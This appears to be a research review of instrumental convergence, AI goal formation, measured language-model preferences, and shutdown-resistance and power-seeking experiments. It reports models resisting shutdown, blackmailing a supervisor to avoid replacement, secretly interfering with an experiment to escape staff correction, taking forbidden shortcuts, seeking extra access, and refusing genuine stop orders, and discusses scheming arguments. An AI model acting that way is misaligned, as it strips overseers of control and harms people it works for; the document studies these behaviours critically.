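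The objection rules out treating a learned goal as a random draw, but it doesn't undermine the idea of training-compatible goals. The CoinRun agent learned a general feature, but the wrong one. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin. Countless strange goals would also have fit those levels, and the agent learned none of them. But developers have to know which features to separate, which is harder when they don't know what a system has learned.

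### Counting functions and counting programs

The random draw is one case of a broader argument. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith has examined an argument of this form about schemers, which are systems that behave well in training to protect some other goal. The argument, which Belrose and Pope criticized, is that training will probably produce schemers because more goals lead to scheming than don't.

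Belrose and Pope also object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 problems. A function that gets those right can give any of the possible sums as its answer to each of the other 99,999,008, so the number of functions that fit the training data is 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008. If these functions were all equally likely, we would expect the network to get about one new problem in 20,000 right. In fact, such networks do generalize to new problems.

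Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Other researchers deliberately trained such networks, which scored almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on the rest. In parameter space, these networks usually lay close to the ones that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training somehow avoids them, so it doesn't sample evenly from the functions that fit the training data.

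The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things, because a function can have many implementations and simple functions have far more of them. As a toy example, another reader treated a network as a one-megabyte computer file, which holds 8 million bits. A table that stores the training data might fill half the file and leave 4 million bits free, so 2^4,000,000 files contain that table. If a program that adds needs a thousand bytes, it leaves 7,992,000 bits free. The files that add then outnumber the files with the table by a factor of 2^3,992,000. A count of programs therefore predicts that networks generalize.

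This makes counting much the same as favoring simplicity, as Byrnes points out in a later discussion. He thinks such a count still favors unwanted goals. Specifying helpfulness takes more information than specifying "the goal is" followed by whatever happens to be in memory, and most goals that could complete that phrase have nothing to do with helpfulness. Training would not remove these goals, because a sufficiently capable system could serve any of them by giving the right answers until training was over.

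Turner had earlier proved a weaker result about simplicity. A program that computes a goal that doesn't favor power can be changed to compute one that does by adding a step that swaps some outcomes. If the swap takes k extra bits to describe, and each extra bit halves a goal's probability, then the goals that favor power have at least 1/2^k of the total probability of those that don't. For k = 10 this is about 0.1%, but Turner considered the bound very loose because it uses only one of many possible swaps.

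Both results are about idealized programs. One of the original essay's two authors saw no reason to expect them to carry over to neural networks, which are very different. Hubinger said he would be happy to count settings of a network's actual parameters, but that nobody understands these well enough. That author replied that the correct calculation would use the distribution from which developers draw the initial parameters, and that this would no longer be a counting argument. In a separate discussion, Belrose added that the argument fails once we reject equal probabilities, whether or not AI systems have real goals.

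Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, which he admits is not very rigorous. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should take seriously the possibility that he went to a Chinese restaurant. We then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting options would have led us to guess wrong about last week, but that gives us little reason to be confident that he avoided Chinese food. Carlsmith argues that we similarly learn little about whether networks scheme from the fact that they don't memorize, unless the same bias explains both.

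Carlsmith seems right about this, and it limits what we can conclude from the addition example. It also makes his own counting argument weak, because any real evidence about the biases of training would quickly outweigh it. He accepts this, and says such evidence would matter more than the philosophical merits of counting.

### What is known about the biases of gradient descent

Some of the evidence is solid. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which wider networks usually generalized better than narrow ones, and never worse, even though wider networks can represent more bad functions. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly.

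It is less certain what these findings imply about goals. Belrose and Pope argue that a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching, and that networks tend not to learn such abrupt changes. They also argue that modern networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would have trouble with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. They estimate the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

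Carlsmith replies that a schemer is consistent in another sense, because it pursues the same goal before and after training. A bias toward smooth functions is evidence against a schemer if the smoothness that matters is in the outputs, but not if the network has learned a planner and a goal. The experiments measured answers to new inputs, so they can't show which description fits an agent. Byrnes thinks the difficulty of deception is some evidence against it in general, but not when we already assume that a system can deceive and make long-term plans.

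Belrose and Pope also say that deep learning strongly favors networks that generalize as people want, because otherwise it would not be economically useful. A critic answered that this mistakes developers' skill for a tendency in the networks. Developers have become good at guessing how a network will generalize, and when it generalizes badly, they collect more varied data and retrain it. The CoinRun agent fits this explanation, since it had no tendency to do what people wanted until they changed the levels.

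Thorstad expects misgeneralization to become rarer and narrower as systems train on more varied data, much as it does in people. In one well-known experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. A system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is less likely to make this mistake, and Thorstad notes that any current language model can explain why it is a mistake. When he suggested the strategy to GPT-4o, it refused on the grounds that the game rewards opened chests.

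Broad training probably removes many mistakes of this kind, since it separates features that occur together in a narrow environment. But the GPT-4o example is weak support for the larger claim. OpenAI released that model in 2024, and Thorstad calls it far from the best. He also asked it about the game instead of having it play. Its answer, like the one about curing cancer, can show that it knows what people want, but not that it would act on that knowledge.

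### Which motivations training selects for

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could reinforce an unwanted goal. A system with such a goal would behave as people prefer as long as it expected them to penalize anything else. This behavior would earn high reward, so the updates would strengthen the goal that had motivated it. Once the system noticed that training had ended, it could seek power more openly.

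*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares three motivations that people have predicted for powerful AI systems: a desire for reward itself, a mixture of habits that depend on context, and an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three can lead to behavior that earns high reward, so reinforcement learning could favor any of them. More generally, we should expect AI systems to have the patterns of thought that training preserves because of the behavior they produce.

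A simple model illustrates what selection can and can't do. Suppose a network contains three competing motivations, and training multiplies a motivation's weight by 1.1 whenever the behavior it favors earns a reward. The first motivation is to do the task as intended. The second is to get reward, and it starts with 1/999 of the first one's weight. The third is a long-term goal that the system protects by getting as much reward as possible. On 2% of the tasks, the grader has a flaw that means only cheating earns the reward.

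After 1,000 tasks, the motivation to get reward has received 20 more rewards than the motivation to do the task as intended, and its disadvantage has shrunk from 999:1 to about 148:1. After 5,000 tasks, it is ahead by about 14:1. The long-term goal has received exactly the same rewards as the motivation to get reward, so the ratio between those two has not changed. If developers fixed the grader, selection would not change any of the ratios.

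In this model, training can separate motivations only through differences in the reward they earn. Any other difference between them comes from their starting weights, which Krakovna and Kramar in effect assumed to be equal. Belrose and Pope think that we can predict a system's goals from the behavior in its training data, since training shapes the system to imitate patterns in that data. A language model's training data include a great deal of human text, in which many kinds of characters pursue many kinds of goals. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that we don't yet know which of these contradictory patterns will have more influence in unfamiliar situations.

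Selection may also not fully determine a model's goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that motivations that produce almost identical behavior in training can lead to radically different results in deployment. It adds that the original account left out an important influence, an AI system's reflection on its own motivations.

*From personas to intentions* discusses "inverse constitution learning", a proposal in which researchers would try to reconstruct the principles that a trained model implicitly follows. Researchers could not use behavior in training alone to distinguish the reward-seeker in the simple model from the system with a long-term goal, however many tasks they examined. The proposal would therefore also use the model's explanations and traces of its internal processing, where the two systems might differ.

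## What the measured preferences of language models look like

Researchers can also infer a trained model's preferences from its choices. In these studies, a preference is a tendency to choose one thing over another, whatever causes it. Many models rank outcomes consistently, as the agents in the theorems do. But their rankings look nothing like random ones, and offering a model an outcome it ranks highly doesn't seem to make it work better.

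### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only the answers A and B. They usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones.

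The researchers assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 1/2. The model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time, and the second over the third equally often. It should then choose the first over the third 98% of the time, and researchers can check this against answers they didn't use for the fit.

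The fit improved steadily with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences became rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting.

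### Why a good fit is not trivial

These fits can fail, even though Shah showed that some utility function fits any behavior, because they assign utilities only to a fixed list of outcomes. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and a model that always answers each pair the same way could answer them in 2^45, or about 35 trillion, different ways. Only about 3.6 million of these, or roughly one in ten million, agree with a ranking of the ten outcomes. If utility could instead depend on the wording of the question and the letter the model gave as its answer, a function that assigned 1 only to the answers the model gave would always fit, and the objection would apply.

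Economists use similar tests on people's purchases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Afriat's 1967 theorem that a finite set of choices fits a concave utility function if and only if it passes a certain consistency test. Language models sometimes fail tests of this kind. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that a single utility function, measured in dollars, could not account for models' answers about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Those answers were estimates of a user's preferences, so they are weaker evidence about the models' own. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asked open-weight models to compare jokes and to choose whom to sacrifice in a moral dilemma, using four wordings and both orders of the options. Several rankings predicted the answers better than one.

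Even a successful fit depends on which differences the researchers ignore. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered A regardless of which outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered B. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way to express indifference when forced to choose and count it as a 50–50 preference, which improved the fit for many models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead requires that an option's label not affect its utility, and a model that always answers A violates this. Ngo's example of the traveler's round trip also raises the problem of which differences to ignore.

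### How much the preferences depend on the question

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they measured barely changed when they translated the questions, introduced typing errors, relabeled the options or put the questions after long software logs. But they ran these checks on only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Their best-known result is less secure. They fitted the utility of saving N lives in a country with the curve a ln N + b, and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This method can turn a weak preference into a large ratio. Suppose a is 0.1 for both countries and the variances are 1/2, as before. A ten-to-one exchange rate then requires the utilities of saving one Japanese person and saving one American to differ by only 0.23, so the model would choose the Japanese person 59% of the time.

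*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the same countries with a rating scale. The scores were more uniform across countries when the scale had a neutral midpoint, and a hierarchy appeared when it didn't. This suggests that part of the hierarchy comes from forcing a choice, though it doesn't prove that the model values all lives equally, since developers may have trained it to give neutral answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that deployment context also changes how a model ranks countries.

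Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test with medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. They asked four models, including two versions of GPT-5, how likely a patient was to have a disease. They separately asked the models to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision, and then calculated which losses for a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral would best explain the answers. For example, if those losses are 5, 1 and 0.5, a model that puts the probability of disease at 30% should defer, because the expected loss is 1.5 for ruling the disease out, 0.7 for diagnosing it and 0.5 for deferring.

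The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of each model's decisions, while the costs that the models reported when asked matched only 24% to 60%. The fit is partly too easy, because some models deferred almost every time, which a very low cost of deferring would explain. More tellingly, adding the model's own earlier probability estimate to the question made it act as though deferring were more costly, even though the estimate gave it no new information about the patient. An agent with fixed preferences would have no reason to do this.

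### Whether the preferences look random

Mazeika and colleagues found that language models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, probably because developers train them on much of the same text. If every rearrangement of a model's values were equally likely, we could not use one model's ranking to predict another's.

People would recognize most of the shared preferences. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, reports that the models preferred saving more lives to fewer, people to animals, and elephants to cockroaches. An agent that preferred cockroaches to people could be just as coherent, but these models did not turn out that way. Counting every rearrangement of their values would badly misjudge what they are likely to choose, because many of the swaps have a very small c in the earlier calculation.

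However, the models' preferences do not simply match human values or what developers asked for. The same post reports that the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims as much more valuable than Christians. GPT-4o ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Developers probably did not intend any of this. Biases shared by many models are also a different problem from random goals, because testing several models may not reveal a mistake they all share.

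Further training can change these rankings. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to reproduce the answers of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. *The Value Axis* (2026) trained 50 models to pick a particular word from a list, using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A measure of value inside each model rose for its preferred word, even when the word appeared in ordinary sentences. Neither experiment used reinforcement learning on long tasks, so they don't show how that kind of training changes what a model prefers.

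### Preferences about the model's own work

A model choosing between descriptions of the world can express a preference about how it acts only if some of the options describe activities. Mazeika and colleagues included some activities, such as spending three hours on an infographic, but treated them like any other outcome. The experimenters had thus already decided what the utility function could depend on, and a good fit doesn't show whether a model gives more weight to results or to its own conduct.

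Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked 20 models to choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models tended to choose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative work of similar length. This difference was larger in more capable models. Almost all the models also preferred questions that led to the kind of writing they produced when free to write anything, which was mostly contemplative essays, often about memory or attention.

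Some of these preferences fit what developers train for. Models chose questions where they could be very helpful and avoided ones where an answer could do harm. But they more strongly avoided questions whose honest answers the user wouldn't want to hear, which an honest and helpful assistant shouldn't do. A business that sells AI for routine office work also has no obvious reason to want models that dislike tedium. The preferences were again similar across models. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for types of question, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but only about 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks from different industries. Wang and colleagues didn't compare these models with people or with models before their final training, so they couldn't determine where the preferences came from.

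The models therefore seem to have preferences about their own activity as well as about the world. This matters because Turner found no general tendency to survive when utility can depend on actions. But a single choice of task doesn't show how far ahead the preference extends. A model that wanted to do as much interesting work as possible over many years would have a reason to protect itself, like the robot that maximized its total twitching.

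### Whether models act on what they prefer

A utility function can predict a model's answers to questions about outcomes without influencing what the model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman tested for such an influence by having their seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. In one version, the promised outcome was one the model had ranked highly, such as saving many lives, and in the other it was one the model had ranked low. Other AI models, which did not see the promise, then judged which piece was better.

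| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the resulting work |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and larger differences in utility didn't raise it. The appeal to effort improved the work, so the models weren't already doing their best and the judges could detect a difference. The harmful causes also affected the models' work, so disbelief in the sponsor probably doesn't explain the result. The simplest reading is that the rankings describe how these models evaluate outcomes but don't motivate them on these tasks. The experiment did not include the most capable models of the time.

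Models' measured preferences predict some of their other behavior. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five frontier models rank possible recipients of donations. When a user asked where to donate, the models' advice closely followed these rankings (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low. But asking for advice is very close to asking for a preference. When the models were told that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a recipient, two did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks with tools.

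Mazeika and colleagues reported that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they answered in free text, for instance about which painting to save from a fire. These are also stated choices, with no real consequences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict their moves in the last round of economic games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would earn for themselves.

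This gap weakens the case that a model with a coherent ranking of outcomes also uses that ranking to plan. Turner still thought the theorems might describe agents that plan this way. Models could still have other goals that guide their work. Finishing the assigned task is an obvious candidate, and none of these lists of outcomes was designed to measure it.

### Consistency in longer tasks

Whether models become more consistent with scale depends on the task. For short choices, they mostly do. Wang and colleagues confirmed that more capable models had fewer circular preferences over questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this correlation arises because weaker models tend to favor an option for its position, whether first or second. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and too weak to distinguish from zero for occupational tasks.

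Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance if its answer changes each time. The share of the error that comes from variance measures how inconsistent the mistakes are. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

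Variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or acted. This was partly because harder problems take longer, but it also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, as if they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

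Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error without unpredictable failures becoming more common. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, variance's share of the error doubles from 25% to 50%, though variance has halved and total error has fallen by three quarters.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence that failures will resemble accidents is better than their evidence that pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. Most of their tasks had a known right answer, and a student who guesses differently each time on a hard exam question doesn't have unstable goals. They also believe that the training objectives for these tasks were not meaningfully wrong. Where an objective is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve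 and other errors shrink.

The findings are relevant to Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which assumes that an agent can bring about the outcome it chooses. An agent whose errors build up over a long task may not be able to do that. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but an agent acting in the world often can't go back and try again.

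## What tests of power-seeking and shutdown resistance show

A model's stated preferences tell us little about what it will do when someone interrupts its work, so researchers have tested behavior more directly by giving language models a task and then a chance to avoid shutdown, gain resources or break a rule. Some models took the chance often. But *Model Incrimination* points out that a concerning action can come from confusion as well as bad intent. A high rate of resistance therefore doesn't by itself support instrumental convergence.

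### What instrumental reasoning predicts

An agent writing a report might try to stay on when its operator announces a shutdown because it has worked out that it can't finish the report once it is off, as in Omohundro's argument about the chess machine. But it could also be doing so because it values survival for its own sake, is imitating computers in science fiction, or tends to continue whatever it has started.

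We can tell some of these explanations apart by changing the situation. An agent that resists shutdown for instrumental reasons should stop when staying on would no longer help with its task, while one that values survival for its own sake should keep resisting. If an agent is imitating fiction, its resistance should depend mainly on how much the scene resembles a story. Instrumental convergence also predicts that the behavior will appear across many tasks, wherever power is useful for them.

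Eagerness to finish the task is the hardest explanation to separate from instrumental reasoning, because both lead an agent to keep working on an unfinished task. They lead to different behavior when gaining power would help only later. An agent that stops writing a report to secure computing time for next month's work is planning ahead, while one that writes faster after a shutdown warning may only be trying to finish the report.

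*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to isolate self-interest. A model decides whether a better-performing system should replace the one in use, first in the role of the current system and then in the role of the replacement. The performance figures are the same both times, so if the answer consistently changes, the role must be the cause. The model might still be playing a character in each role rather than acting from self-interest.

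### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran the best-known shutdown tests. In the version Thorstad describes, thirteen models solved a series of math problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

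Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined whether unclear instructions could explain such results. It reports about 1,000 runs of each version of a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Instructions and timing | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the task | 100% |
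| The same, but a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown after the task | 100% |

The measure was stricter than Palisade's. Looking around the file system or trying to hand in answers early counted as a failure, so Gemini, which complied in 7% of runs, didn't necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93%. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

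The researchers concluded that the models failed to identify which instruction took priority. When Gemini failed to comply after an advance instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, so some of the resistance may have been an attempt to solve a puzzle.

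The results are strong evidence against a general desire to survive, at least in this setting. They are weaker evidence against instrumental reasoning, because it also predicts the result in the last row of the table. A model that has finished its task no longer needs to stay on. A commenter on the study suggested that the models may recognize that avoiding shutdown is useful but care more about following explicit instructions.

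One of the researchers replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the task the model is doing. In the general kind, training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it can. The researcher thought the narrow kind and instruction-following together fully explained the results. The commenter saw no real difference between the two kinds, since a model that thought harder would notice that survival helps with many more tasks.

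The narrow kind is still instrumental reasoning, as the commenter says, but a model could reason this way about every task it receives without having a goal that outlasts the task. A test with one short task can't show whether the model has such a goal. Thorstad adds that resisting shutdown in Palisade's test caused no significant harm, and that most of the resistance remaining after clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

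### Blackmail under threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models in fictional crises. In one, a model with access to a company's emails learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

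The experiments varied whether the model faced a threat of replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. Either pressure alone could lead some models to misbehave. With neither, the models almost always behaved safely.

Instrumental reasoning can explain misbehavior when a model faces a goal conflict, because the harmful act serves its assigned goal. It explains blackmail less well when the model faces only the threat of replacement. If the new model would pursue the same goal equally well, keeping the old one in service does little to advance that goal. A preference for survival or imitation of fiction explains this case better.

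*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticizes the design because the prompts emphasized the model's goal and the harmful act was the only way to preserve it. A model might have treated the situation as a problem to solve. Some models also justified their actions by citing the company's interests rather than their own. The review describes a self-preservation tendency in models as only weakly plausible.

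Anthropic came to favor the explanation that the model had learned from fiction what an AI does when someone tries to switch it off. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic believes the behavior came mainly from this early training on text, and that later safety training failed to remove it because that training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model didn't use tools.

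Changing the training data reduced the misbehavior. Training a model on examples of resisting similar temptations reduced its misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, but adding explanations of its values to the same responses reduced it to 3%. In another experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. We would expect these results if models imitate characters, but they are not decisive. The documents might also have made the model care more about people, which would give it less reason to blackmail anyone even if it reasoned instrumentally.

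Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a small replication with 48 responses to the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, no model carried out the harmful act either, although some responses hit the length limit partway through a refusal. Newer models may recognize these scenarios because they are now famous, and *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public ones.

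Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new kinds of failure. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a planned experiment on an AI model and interfered with it in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Its apparent motive was disagreement with the experiment, not survival. In the run they describe in detail, it chose secrecy because it expected the staff to undo any open interference, which is instrumental reasoning about oversight. But the researchers had refined the scenario partly by testing it on this model, and the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of the 20 runs. The result shows that such behavior is possible but not how common it is.

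### Whether reinforcement training makes it worse

If rewarding results makes models care about outcomes, as Byrnes argues, reinforcement learning should increase instrumental behavior. Yufei He and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing reinforcement-trained models with others on InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios on topics such as shutdown, self-replication and deception. Another AI model judges whether each answer shows instrumental reasoning. However, the models differ in much more than whether they had reinforcement training.

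*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided this problem by testing 16 versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of its training. The share of answers with instrumental reasoning was 25% after the model learned from example answers and 38% after it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The share reached 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. For a larger version of the model, it started at 36% and ended at 22%.

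This is evidence against a steady increase, but several things limit it. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason at greater length, so later versions may have reached the limit before saying anything the judge would count. The training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems, rather than the long projects Byrnes worries about most.

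Scores on the same benchmark also depend heavily on the prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) added one of two short endings to each scenario. One instructed the model to put its objective first and preserve its ability to act, and the other instructed it to be transparent and accept being overridden. Qwen3-30B Instruct gave instrumental answers 82% of the time with the first ending and 3% with the second. The 82% mostly measures obedience, because the model had instructions to preserve itself and didn't have to infer that survival is useful.

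Developers could also train the behavior directly. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on answers that argued against its own shutdown by citing losses such as unfinished work. The tendency carried over to 36 new scenarios about shutdown and replacement. A model can therefore learn from examples to give instrumental reasons for surviving, so those reasons are poor evidence that it worked them out for itself.

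### Changing whether the shortcut is useful

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran the experiment that best separates instrumental reasoning from rival explanations. They gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team or interfering with a shutdown control. The prompts never mentioned the shortcut. They ran every task under eight conditions, with 210 runs per condition. The table shows six of the conditions.

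| Condition | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 (1.9%) |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 (1.9%) |
| Vague rules, official route open | 14 (6.7%) |
| Permitted and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Permitted but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

The most important comparison is between the fourth and fifth rows, where the models had permission to take the shortcut. They almost never took it when it wouldn't help, and they took it most often when they couldn't finish the task any other way. A tendency to break rules or play dramatic roles would not produce this pattern, and the tasks contained little drama. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly mentioned that the task might be a test.

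The evidence for convergence across goals is weaker. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts, and two Gemini models took 57 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Some of the shortcuts also had little to do with power. For example, using another account to submit a job before a deadline helps with little besides that job.

Raising the stakes had no effect, which is surprising if the models were weighing the value of success against a dislike of breaking rules. In the earlier example of an AI that could disable its monitoring software, a large enough project always outweighed a fixed dislike. Perhaps calling a task critical didn't make these models value it more. Eagerness to finish the task fits the transcripts well, since the models usually tried the official route first and turned to the shortcut when that route stalled. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no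 direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether models seek more power than a task requires, which is closer to the general kind of convergence. Seven models worked as system administrators on a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge flagged 51 cases of power-seeking, and people confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. When the researchers told a model to seek power, the judge flagged all 40 runs, so it could at least recognize obvious cases.

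Researchers threatened to terminate any model that passed fewer than 70% of its tests, but the threat didn't increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 1% of tasks with the threat and 2% without it. But the obvious way to avoid termination was to do the work well. When its score was too low, Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to fix earlier failures and gave the threshold as its reason. It was trying to avoid termination, but in a way its operators would probably welcome.

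Models sought power in 8.7% of cases where they needed 16 to 20 steps for a task, compared with 1.0% where they needed five or fewer. This might be because extra access helps more when a task is hard. Some instances of power-seeking were mistakes. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes started on later tasks it hadn't been assigned because it had seen their names in a list. The tasks were also short, so the models had little reason to gather resources for later.

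### Stop requests that a model can check

Some models in *SysAdmin* refused genuine orders to abandon a task because they thought the orders were fake. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these orders, calling them attempts at manipulation. Such a refusal might look like self-preservation when the model is only being cautious about who is giving it orders.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) addressed this by letting models check a request's digital signature. They inserted requests to stop into recorded programming sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. The next table gives their results for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with and without the signature check. The last column shows how many of 32 fake requests, planted in the files it was working on, each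 model stopped for without a signature check.

| Model | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

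Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ignored almost a quarter of the requests to stop that it couldn't verify, but it stopped every time it could check. Its earlier refusals therefore probably weren't attempts to survive. But doubt about authority doesn't explain every failure. In the sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine.

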